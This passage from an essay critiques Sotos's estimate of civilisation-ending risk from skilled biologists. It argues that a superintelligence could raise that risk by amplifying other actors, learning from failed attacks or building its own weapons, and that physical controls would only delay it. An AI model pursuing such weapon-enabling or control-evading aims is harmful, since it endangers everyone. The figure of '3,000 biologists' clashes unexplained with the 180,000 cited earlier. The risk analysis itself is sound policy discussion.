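Sotos may also overestimate how dangerous people are. He counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, as a rough guide to how many might have the skill to end civilisation. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, civilisation's median lifespan would be 3.8 years, and it would have had only about a 17% chance of surviving the ten years after 2015. Its survival is some evidence that fewer people had the ability or that each was less likely to use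 it. If the risk from people is lower, a superintelligence could increase the total risk by more.

His model also assumes that the actors are independent and that each one's yearly chance of success stays the same. A superintelligence could change other actors' chances. If it made each of the 3,000 biologists ten times as likely to succeed, the median would fall to 23 years, even if it never attacked anyone itself. It could also learn from failed attempts or invent weapons that nobody else had. An aligned superintelligence might instead help detect attacks and make everyone else less dangerous.

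Sotos recommends concentrating on the weapons and on the specialised software that makes them easier to build. This is sensible even if he underestimates superintelligence, because tight controls on nuclear weapons and dangerous laboratories would hinder both people and machines. Controls might also delay a superintelligence that needed to make or obtain physical equipment to carry out its plan. They would help much less once it could build its own weapons.
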